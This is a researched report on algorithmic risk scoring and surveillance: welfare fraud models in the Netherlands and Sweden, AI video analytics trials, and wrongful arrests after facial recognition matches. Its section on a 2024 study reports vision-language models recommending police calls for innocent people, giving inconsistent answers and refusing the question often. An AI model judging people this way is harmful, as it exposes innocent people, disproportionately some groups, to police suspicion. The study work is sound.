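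The model's selections were very unequal, but the widest gap came from investigations that started with a suspicion about a childcare agency and spread to the parents who used it. A simple rule about large benefits was also far from neutral. Replacing the model would have left these other selection methods in place. The ratios don't account for how often each group made mistakes, so they can't show how much of the gap reflected differences in the claims. The government later conceded to the Tweede Kamer that the selection for manual checks had produced an "unintended inequality".

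### Rotterdam from the inside

The Rotterdam model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationship history, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports requested and received the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts.

The journalists could then run an experiment that they could not have run on caseworkers. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both with the model. Any difference in scores had to come from how the model treated sex.

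Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch, and those with long-running money problems were more than twice as likely as those without. When the journalists changed every profile to that of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they changed every profile to that of a single Dutch man. Turkish speakers appeared less often than expected among the high scorers, so the scores did not simply divide natives from foreigners.

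Age had the strongest influence on the model's scores, and young people received the highest. Yet people under 27, who made up about 7 per cent of recipients, were only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data. Some past investigations had followed anonymous tips, and others were sweeps of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The training data mixed people from these sweeps with people the city had picked at random.

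Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because it didn't have the outcome for each person. It also tested the model on people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of recipients. Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It had changed the model's inputs four times to try to remove bias before it suspended the system in 2021.

### Sweden, where the outcomes were known

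In the Swedish case, by contrast, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* got the model's results, but nobody outside the social insurance agency knows what the model took into account. The agency had refused to release the results, so the reporters asked its supervisory body, which held the same dataset.

The benefit pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2017 the agency investigated 5,082 applicants picked by the model and another 1,047 picked at random. The random sample shows how often each kind of applicant makes mistakes when they haven't been selected for looking risky. The table compares each group with its opposite, and 1 means equal treatment.

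| Group | Chance of selection | Chance of selection if there was no mistake | Share of selected people with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Foreign background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| No university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.2 |
| Income below the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.1 |

The result for women is hard to defend. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, but the model picked women 50% more often, and investigators found slightly fewer mistakes among the women it picked than among the men.

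The evidence conflicts for people of foreign background. Those who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as people of Swedish background who had made none. But investigators found mistakes more often when they checked people of foreign background, so an outcome test alone would suggest that the model applied a lower threshold to people of Swedish background.

Part of the explanation is that the model picked only the highest-scoring applicants, about one in 200. A small difference between groups' average scores produces a large relative difference in how many of their members score that high. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is three-tenths of a standard deviation higher. If the cutoff is the lower group's average, 62 per cent of the higher group and 50 per cent of the lower group score above it, a ratio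 of 1.2. If the agency raises the cutoff until only 0.5 per cent of the lower group scores above it, 1.1 per cent of the higher group does, a ratio of 2.3. An agency can therefore have a real reason to think one group slightly riskier and still investigate that group far out of proportion to its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports found this kind of excess for all four groups.

The agency replied that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But an investigation can leave people waiting for money. The agency also had its own fairness test, which this model would have passed. A model failed the first step only if a group's share of the people selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse calculated that the agency could have selected nearly four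 times as many women as men without failing.

The data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model before the inspection finished, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. The agency said it wanted to check the model against the EU's new AI rules. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it their absence records. Officials can use these to check whether a parent was off work on a given day, so predicting which kinds of parents cheat is less important.

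### The case for selecting by risk

An agency that can't check everybody has to choose whom to check, and it can reasonably want to bother as few honest people as possible. In a random sample of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, about 21 per cent had broken a rule, knowingly or not. According to the city's own evaluation, the model performed 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means 315 breaches in every 1,000 checks instead of 210, the city could find the same number of breaches with a third fewer checks. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at the model's error curve and called it "essentially random guessing", but even a weak model can spare some people a home visit.

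Police forecasting has a similar defence. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the algorithm in Los Angeles and Kent. In the Los Angeles trial, it predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. It adds that a randomised trial of another forecasting model, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

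Defenders also say that a model is easier to correct than a caseworker, because testers can change an applicant's sex and run the model again, which they can't do with a caseworker's mind. This is a good argument, and the Rotterdam audit illustrates it best, although the city had written a script to test for bias and never used it.

The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt attacked the efficiency argument in *Against Prediction* (2007). He pointed out that catching more offenders per check does not necessarily mean fewer offences, because people respond to how closely officials watch them. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 offenders in the first and 50 in the second. An agency checks 100 people at random in each group and catches 15 offenders in total. It then moves 50 checks from the second group to the first. In the first group, only five people stop offending, because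 they have few other ways to get by. In the second, ten people start, because they are now less likely to be checked.

The agency now catches about 17 people instead of 15, so its managers report an improvement, but total offending has risen from 150 to 155. The first group commits 61 per cent of the offences but makes up 83 per cent of the people caught. Anyone who uses those records to plan next year's checks will shift even more checks to that group, an effect Harcourt called a ratchet.

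The first half of his argument depends on how strongly each group responds, which is rarely known. If the group under more scrutiny is the more responsive one, total offending falls and the efficiency argument still holds. This half also has less force for welfare, where many of the "offences" are mistakes on a form that deterrence would not prevent. The ratchet, however, works even if nobody changes their behaviour, as long as officials read their records as a fair sample of who offends.

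Biased labels undermine the defence at an earlier point, because "more wrongdoing per check" depends on what the agency has decided to call wrongdoing. The Swedish agency counted an application as fraud if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, without asking whether the parent had meant it. On that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the figure falls to just over 6 per cent. A model trained on such labels may learn to flag parents who are disorganised but not dishonest.

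### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems with a model called Smart Check, which was to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and gave Lighthouse Reports the model and the results of its tests.

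The model still treated groups differently. How differently depends on the question, as the figures for the original version show.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Needed no investigation, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

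By the first three measures the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was unfair to Dutch ones. No amount of tuning can make all of these equal. If *p* is the share of a group that really needs investigating, *t* the share of those people whom the model catches, and *d* the share of flags that are wrong, then the chance of a flag for someone who needs no investigation is:

p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × t

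If *p* differs between two groups, at least one of the other quantities must differ too, unless the model makes no false accusations. In this data *p* is 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. Those shares depend on which files city staff thought were worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgements were subjective, so some of the difference could come from how staff judged the files.

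Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would face the same burden of needless investigations. In a trial that used recent applications but had no consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and more to those whose files had been in order. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared, but a gap in false flags for parents, which the reweighting had not targeted, grew wider.

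The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a flag. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The gap between women and men may be partly due to chance. If 15 per cent of applicants were wrongly flagged and half of all applicants were women, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

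Amsterdam's model had no sensitive inputs and was biased anyway, so leaving them out is not enough to prevent bias. The model also passed a fairness test, then failed the same test a few months later on new applicants. Cancelling it did not restore fair treatment, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured and had not corrected. In the Pulitzer Center article, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, says that this was also a decision, though it looked like "no decision".

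It doesn't show whether a better model could outperform the caseworkers. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model was likely to flag too many. A higher threshold would have fixed that, and the team wanted another year to try to improve the model. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has explained it.

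Many of the people Smart Check would have scored did not want even an improved version. An advisory council that included benefit recipients told the city in 2022 that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that an experiment on everyone's rights was out of proportion to the problem. Hilde Weerts, a researcher in Eindhoven, thinks discrimination is almost impossible to rule out in such systems. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, published in April 2026 by her university's news site, Cursor, she said governments might do better to prevent fraud than to hunt for it afterwards. Hans de Zwart, who had informally advised Amsterdam on its algorithms, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

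## AI models that interpret video, text and linked records

Welfare models like Rotterdam's score people on details officials have already collected. Newer software can interpret video and ordinary language, so an organisation can sort people by what they appear to be doing, or by any description staff can type. Unlike live facial recognition, this software works without a watchlist, so it can pick out anyone in view.

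The simplest kind is behaviour detection. A program finds the people and objects in each picture and applies a rule, such as raising an alert if somebody stays in a marked zone for more than ten minutes. Staff choose the zone and the time limit. Cromatica, the system Graham and Wood described, did a crude version of this by tracking blobs of colour.

Free-text search lets an operator type "man in a red hood" and see matching footage from many cameras. A common method uses a model trained on pictures with captions. The model turns both pictures and words into vectors (lists of numbers), and gives similar vectors to a picture and a sentence that describes it. If t is the vector for the typed words and vᵢ the vector for image i, the software scores each image by

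(t · vᵢ) / (|t| |vᵢ|)

and shows the highest scorers. Unless it also applies a threshold, some images always come top, so on a day when nobody wore a red hood the search may return people in red hats. Even a perfect search returns everyone dressed like the suspect.

Vision-language models take questions about pictures and answer in sentences. Users can ask about facts, such as whether a man is carrying a bag, or ask for a judgement, such as whether somebody should call the police. Language models can also answer an officer's questions about records, by turning each question into a database query and summarising the results.

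### Too many images for too few operators

The camera operators of the 1990s judged people by age, race and clothes partly because they couldn't watch everyone. SNCF, the French national railway, now has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the official assessment of a French trial of behaviour detection (Comité d'évaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images*, 2025). If 50 operators each watched 20 cameras at once, more than 98 per cent of the cameras would still be unwatched.

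Software can examine every picture, as Norris foresaw in 1995. Whether this makes surveillance more equal depends on why operators watched some groups more than others. The bias should shrink if operators used stereotypes to save time, since software can apply one rule to everybody, but it should grow if managers wanted those groups watched. At the Inner City site, operators had orders to prioritise Black youths but hardly monitored most of the 16 cameras. Software could have followed the same orders on every camera, day and night.

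People still have to check the alerts, so human attention remains scarce. Cannes ran detection software on 17 cameras during its film festival in May 2024, with one police officer on each shift to handle the alerts. The software produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock. Officers processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look.

For later events, Cannes raised the alert threshold to reduce the officers' workload. The officers were much happier with the result, but a higher threshold can also make the system miss real incidents. As in the facial recognition trials in London, the number of available staff influenced whom the system flagged.

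### What worked at the Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of AI video analysis at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until the end of March 2025. The software could detect eight kinds of event, from overcrowding to fires, but could not use facial recognition or other biometric data. It also did not use the colour of people's clothes, so a search for a red hood would have been outside the trial.

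The table shows the results that RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, recorded during the Olympics.

| Type of alert | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts that needed follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| Crowd too dense | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 78% | 2 |

The software also detected people and vehicles going the wrong way well. It did badly at detecting fires, which it confused with headlights and illuminated signs. It also did badly at detecting people who had fallen, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Only Cannes tested gun detection. At the festival, the software raised alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some of the guns police officers were wearing. By the Christmas market, it could detect soldiers' weapons but still confused guns with bag straps and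 pushchairs.

Correct alerts were often useless. Of 102 objects that the software correctly reported as unattended in SNCF stations during the Olympics, 81 were cleaning equipment. In Cannes, officers went to check a weapon at the Christmas market and found a blunt sword won at the funfair. The trial led to very few interventions. The Paris police made one, and SNCF made four during the Olympic and Paralympic Games. This was partly because an exceptional number of police were on the streets, and they would have noticed most trouble without the software.

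These figures measure how often an alert was right, but not how many incidents the software missed. To count missed incidents, somebody has to watch the same footage or stage incidents, and the operators rarely did. The Comité d'évaluation had asked for more such tests.

The clearest sign of unequal treatment was that the abandoned-object detector sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, for objects. The committee doesn't say how often this happened. SNCF recorded 168 false alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics and attributed 94 to station furniture and 35 to reflections, puddles and the like, which leaves a rough maximum of 39 that could have been people. Such an alert may only cause an operator to glance at a screen, but the committee recognised the risk that a station could use the alerts to find and remove homeless people.

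The committee found no case of discriminatory use of the system. It noted that RATP chose stations because they were near an event or busy interchanges, and that the trial covered varied sites. This is reasonable evidence about where the operators ran the software, but not about whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others.

Staff already wanted the software to do more. One RATP employee wanted it to detect unlicensed street sellers, a group that the English operators of the 1990s had also thought out of place. RATP staff also asked for a way to follow individuals without biometrics, and SNCF operators wanted to search for people automatically. These were only requests, for uses the law did not permit, but they show how a system built to detect intruders on railway tracks could come to sort people by trade or appearance with little new equipment.

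The Sénat, France's upper house, concluded that the trial's results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. Parliament later revived the trial until the end of 2027. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, opposed extending it to 2030 and to places permanently at risk of terrorism or serious violence. The government sought to restore the extension with another amendment. La Quadrature du Net campaigns against algorithmic video surveillance. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists the technology among the measures in a security law that France's Constitutional Council upheld almost entirely that summer.

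### A year at Willesden Green

London Underground tried a wider range of detections at Willesden Green, a station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations*, a review by Transport for London, the body that ran the trial, says that the software produced more than 44,000 alerts from analogue cameras about 20 years old. Over 26,000 concerned fare evasion. Supervisors received about 19,000 of the others, or 55 a day, and acknowledged just over 60 per cent. (The totals include alerts that staff set off on purpose to test the system.)

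Some of the aims were plainly protective. The software produced 59 alerts for wheelchairs, so that staff could help people who hadn't realised the station had no lift. It also reported people who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or crossed the yellow line on the platform. TfL had based some of its time limits on how people behaved before past suicide attempts. Most of the 1,953 bench alerts were probably for people in no danger, such as passengers waiting for a friend. But a supervisor may think it worthwhile to check on 100 people needlessly in order to find one who is in danger.

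TfL also wanted to detect aggression but could not obtain what it needed to train a model for it. Instead, the software detected raised arms, because aggressive people often raise them, and recorded the gesture under "acts of aggression". People also raise their arms for harmless reasons, such as waving to a friend. The software reported raised arms 66 times, and staff reported no workplace violence during the trial. TfL points out that an employee who felt threatened could also raise their arms to call for help. That is a sensible use of the rule, but it doesn't justify recording other people's raised arms as aggression.

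Similarly, the alert for a person on the floor detected passengers who had fallen and needed help, but also rough sleepers and beggars at the station's entrances. TfL says this let staff watch the situation remotely and provide "care and assistance". At the Oslo shopping mall that Sætnan and colleagues studied, guards often escorted such people out. Homelessness isn't one of the alert's criteria, but homeless people are more likely to set it off, and what happens to them next depends on the station's policy.

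The project's aims changed while the trial was running. At first the software blurred every face and TfL kept images for 14 days. After the first six months, TfL decided to use the system against persistent fare evaders, so it removed the blurring from people whom the software had caught evading fares. It also asked to be able to link incidents involving the same person and keep those images for longer. TfL could now use the same cameras to build up a record of people who had previously been anonymous. This supports Graham and Wood's view that an organisation's aims matter more than its technology. The change had little effect because it relied on staff to recognise and report repeat offenders, and they didn't send in enough reports to build a single case.

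The trial also shows that staff can quickly correct a rule once they notice a mistake. The software kept reporting parents who went through the ticket gates with their children as fare evaders, especially at school travel times. TfL reset it to ignore anyone shorter than the gate, which was faster than correcting the habits of 25 human operators would have been. TfL has since supported a trial at Custom House station in east London of a system that looks for objects and people on the tracks, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

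### Asking a model whether to call the police

The French and London systems applied fixed rules, whereas users can ask a vision-language model for an open-ended assessment of a video. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this with 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras had shared publicly in 2019 in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each video showed one person. Paid annotators recorded the person's activity, sex and skin tone, and whether it was day or night. In 39 per cent of the videos, the annotators saw a theft or a break-in.

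The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to three models that are now long out of date. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether the police should be called, asking each question three times.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended the police when there was no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
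| Disagreement between repeated runs on the same video | 0.8% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

(GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 80 per cent of the time. Its figures leave out refusals, so they come from far fewer videos.)

The answers to the two questions often conflicted. In one video, a visitor waited at a front door. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening but recommended calling the police because the visitor might be stealing mail. The two answers aren't always inconsistent, since a person can reasonably call the police about a prowler before any crime takes place. But in mostly minority neighbourhoods, Claude 3 Sonnet recommended calling the police for about 45 per cent of videos whether or not they showed a crime, so its advice there was almost useless for telling whether anything was wrong.

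The results by neighbourhood are harder to interpret. When Jain and colleagues directly compared the videos that showed no crime, no model recommended calling the police significantly more often in minority neighbourhoods than in white ones. A difference appeared only in a regression that controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person and other features of the neighbourhood. With these held constant, GPT-4 recommended calling the police about 6 percentage points less often in a neighbourhood where the white share of residents was 20 points higher, and Gemini about 3 points less often. The estimate for Claude was smaller and could be due to chance.

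When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 65 per cent of cases in majority-white neighbourhoods and 52 per cent in other neighbourhoods. Calling the police helps the householder in those cases, so the difference also favoured majority-white neighbourhoods.

The researchers never told the models where a video came from, so any real effect must come from something in the pictures, such as the houses, or from behaviour that the annotators' six categories didn't capture. Time of day mattered more. With the other factors held constant, all three models recommended calling the police at least 33 percentage points more often at night.

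Darker skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police, and Gemini was slightly less likely to do so, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers. This doesn't rule out racial bias in other tasks. Jain and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Fraser and Kiritchenko, in which models captioned AI-generated pictures of crime-related scenes. The captions for Black men were more likely to mention violence and to describe weapons that weren't there.

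The factors the researchers measured explained only 10 to 37 per cent of the variation in the models' recommendations. The researchers call the rest arbitrary, which goes too far, because it includes the effects of clothing, facial expressions and objects, some of which could be good reasons for suspicion. The sample consisted of videos that householders had thought worth sharing with their neighbours, so a camera that mostly records postmen might produce a lower rate of needless recommendations. Even at a rate of 2 per cent, though, a house with 20 visitors a day would get nearly three a week.

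Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report the opposite error in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*: such models are biased towards normality and often miss crimes. This fits the earlier results, in which the models hardly ever answered that a crime was happening. The researchers added a deliberate "criminal bias" in a final step that looks for anomalies. On difficult low-resolution footage, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of incidents found, by 11.8 percentage points. The F1 score can improve even when the remaining false alarms fall mainly on one group, so anyone who makes a model more likely to flag crimes should also count the additional people flagged in each group.

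*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of such weaknesses, still lists the conflict between the crime and police answers, but illustrates it with the original GPT-4 example, which does not show whether current models do better or worse.

In the experiments, some models judged similar scenes inconsistently. Nobody acted on the models' answers, so the experiments don't show whether such judgments lead police to visit minority streets more often. That would depend on whether a company builds such a model into its cameras, who buys the cameras, and whether householders or the police follow the model's advice.

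### Searching for cars and faces

Linked records are already in wide use. Flock Safety, an American company, began in 2017 after one of its founders reported break-ins near his home and the police told him they could do nothing without the burglars' number plates. Its network now has 120,000 cameras that read plates and use AI to identify and follow vehicles. In *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, an article from the French data protection authority's research unit, Chatellier (2026) attributes the company's success to its price and above all to the links between local systems, which together amount to a national one. Cases of misuse multiplied in 2026, and some customers ended their contracts. These cases show that people with access have abused the network, but not how often or whether the abuse affects some groups more than others.

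Even an honest search can cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose the police ask which cars passed near two burglaries. If n₁ cars passed the first and n₂ the second, out of N cars in the area, and their journeys were unrelated, the expected number that passed both is:

n₁ × n₂ / N

If 5,000 of an area's 200,000 cars passed each of two burglary sites, about 125 would pass both by coincidence. The real number would probably be higher, because people who live or work nearby drive the same roads repeatedly. If a language model then summarised the result as "125 vehicles linked to both burglaries", the sentence would be accurate but could make 125 drivers look like suspects, and people who live near the cameras would be most at risk of this.

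US immigration agents can also search by face, using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone and compare the picture with government databases. As with the phone scans in South Wales, the agent chooses whom to scan, so even accurate software can't make that choice fair. The disparity in South Wales is a reason to ask for the same records in the United States, but it can't show what American agents do.

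Hong Kong's police have been installing street cameras on a large scale since 2024 and adding AI to them. Kondi's study of procurement records places the city within the same surveillance architecture as Xinjiang. This shared design makes similar sorting possible, but Hong Kong's police could set their cameras to look for very different things from those in Xinjiang.

### Auditing a prompt

The best argument for these systems is that their instructions are written down. An auditor can read a vision-language model's prompt, run it on thousands of videos and run it again with one word changed. GPT-4's answers about the same video hardly ever varied, so a test of that version would have been a good guide to its later answers. Norris and Armstrong had to sit beside camera operators for 592 hours to find out whom they followed and why, and no one could rerun the operators' decisions.

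If a police force kept every free-text search, an auditor could count how many mentioned race, hoods or begging, and compare them with the descriptions victims had given. The French trial required a log of alerts and how staff handled them. SNCF said its records of who did what should allow regular audits.

But auditors find only the biases they think to test for. Jain and colleagues expected skin tone to matter but found an association with the neighbourhood instead. An auditor can swap "he" for "she" in a text and see whether the answer changes, but can't easily make a street look as if more white people live there without also changing the houses, the cars and how wealthy the residents seem.

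Results also depend on the model. GPT-4 and Gemini disagreed in 30 per cent of cases when given the same videos and the same question about the police, and GPT-4 and Claude disagreed in 77 per cent. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and may become obsolete when the supplier updates the model.

A record of the instruction also does not always explain the result. In the French trial, the screen showed staff what kind of event the software had detected but did not mark it in the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred to leave it out so that its staff would examine the scene for themselves and not just the marked area.

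## What being sorted does to people: case reports, surveys and behaviour

Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, spent about 30 hours in jail in January 2020 because software had matched an old photograph of him with a blurred picture of a thief. The most detailed account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for him. It gives his side of the case, but Detroit's police chief at the time had called the detective's work "sloppy".

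### From a blurred picture to an arrest

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras never got a clear view of his face, but a salesperson had talked to him for about 25 seconds. The police did nothing for five months. Then, as a first step, a detective sent off a dark still from the video in March 2019, and the Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on it.

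They sent back a sheet that listed Williams as an "investigative lead". The software had picked out his expired driving licence photograph, but a newer one that the state also held had not come up as a likely match. The sheet carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest. It included no similarity score or other candidates, and the Detroit police didn't ask for them.

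Williams went from candidate to suspect after another detective, Donald Bussa, took over the case in May and put his photograph in a set of six to show to a witness. Shinola didn't want its employees to have to appear in court, and Bussa failed to get any of them to look at the pictures. In July he showed them to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. Detectives had told her about the facial recognition match, and she picked Williams while holding a still from the video.

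Bussa requested an arrest warrant that day. He described the search result as a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor wasn't an eyewitness. A supervisor from the timekeeping office, who had no experience of investigations, approved the request. Prosecutors and a magistrate then approved it without seeing the video.

Several simple checks could have cleared Williams:

- **His whereabouts:** nobody asked where he had been. He was driving home from work, outside Detroit.
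- **The picture:** from April 2019 the department's crime intelligence unit had to check image quality and have a second examiner review each lead, but it didn't have to go back over old searches.
- **Other evidence:** Bussa thought the thief had also robbed other shops. The police had a number plate from those thefts, and it had no connection with Williams.

In September 2019 the department stopped using facial recognition for non-violent thefts but left the warrant for Williams's arrest in force. Officers arrested him in his driveway the following January, in front of his wife and two small daughters. The next day he held the still beside his face, and the detectives questioning him realised he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

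According to the complaint, Williams has since been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, and his elder daughter turned the family portrait around because she and her sister cried whenever they saw it. Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to change how its police use the technology, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match. If police suspect an innocent man because of an anonymous tip, a witness who guesses among six photographs has a one in six chance of picking him. But software picks a man because he looks like the person in the picture, so asking somebody to compare his face with the same picture mostly repeats the software's comparison. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

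### The known American cases

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. By June 2026 the total was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). There are probably at least 16, because the ACLU's list of states didn't include Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a cheque fraud at a bank he had not visited (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

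Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. All these totals depend as much on which errors were publicized as on how many occurred.

The ACLU says that most of the 14 people on its list are Black. Biometric Update notes that all three people known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit are Black. But several of the more recently publicised cases involve white people, including Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, and Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Florida.

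Black people make up about a seventh of the US population, so eight of 14 is far more than their share. The fairer comparison is with the people police search for, because false matches usually link people of the same sex and ethnic group. If half of all searches were for Black suspects, about half of the people falsely matched would be Black even if the software were unbiased. The breakdown therefore can't show whether the software, the choice of searches or the quality of the checks caused the disparity.

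Dillon's arrest was one of several described in 2026 news reports about police around Jacksonville, Florida. In 2024 police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy pictures through a facial recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. He lived more than 300 miles away and told police he had never been to the town. A restaurant worker picked him from a line-up, and police obtained a warrant without telling the court about evidence that pointed to his innocence. Staff knew the suspect as a "regular", and number plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's car near the restaurant around that time.

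Minor (2026) reports in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* that police called the facial recognition result a 93 per cent match. A witness or a judge could easily mistake that for a 93 per cent chance of guilt.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also wrongly arrested a North Carolina man named Richardson. The ACLU says he spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Richardson told Action News Jax that he had spent over 50 days in "the most worst jail ever". The local prosecutor's office has identified two such cases, his and Dillon's. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old father, under the name "Nick", who may be Richardson or a third man.

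The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system that matched Dillon, rejects the blame. "Facial recognition results are never matches," it said in a statement quoted in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), adding that officers must establish grounds for arrest by independent means. The office describes the software correctly, but Michigan printed the same warning on the sheet about Williams, and he was arrested anyway. British police inspectors have also found investigators who mistook a lead for evidence.

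### Why cases don't give a rate

The cases show how a false match can lead to jail, but not how often, because many people probably never learn that software picked them out. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on it ran a search and replied with her name. Police in one county heard that facial recognition was involved, but police in two others heard only that the suspect had been "recognized". If she had been charged only in those two counties, her lawyers might never have found out about the software.

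The full extent of wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors in the US is unknown because police have few duties to disclose their use of the technology, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). A wrongful arrest is more likely to become known if the person has a strong alibi and a willing lawyer than if they plead guilty to get out of jail.

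Calculating a rate of wrongful arrests also requires the number of facial recognition searches, and Detroit is one of the few places with both figures. Its police ran 100 searches in 2023, one of which led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in a cell on suspicion of carjacking. They ran 136 searches in 2021, with no wrongful arrest on the ACLU's list. One in 236 would be a high rate for such a serious mistake, but it rests on a single arrest and on two years chosen because the figures are available. It also doesn't show whether Detroit's detectives arrest fewer innocent people when they rely on eyewitnesses and tips instead.

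A list of arrests also leaves out mistakes that never reach the police. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. Bad matches led staff to confront customers and sometimes throw them out, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff once searched an 11-year-old girl.

### People who avoid being recorded

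Scrutiny can also change what people do afterwards. The sociologist Sarah Brayne tested whether people who have dealt with the police avoid institutions that keep records, a behaviour she calls "system avoidance" (*Surveillance and System Avoidance*, 2014). The fear behind it has some basis. In one American programme, officials telephoned people with outstanding warrants, told them there was a problem with their food stamps or that they were due a bonus, and arrested them when they came to the welfare office. The programme led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006.

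Brayne used a survey of 15,170 Americans aged 18 to 26. About a fifth had been stopped and questioned by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned. She compared this group with the rest, adjusting for education, work, family background and self-reported drug use, theft and violence. Some of the figures on bank accounts came from a smaller survey.

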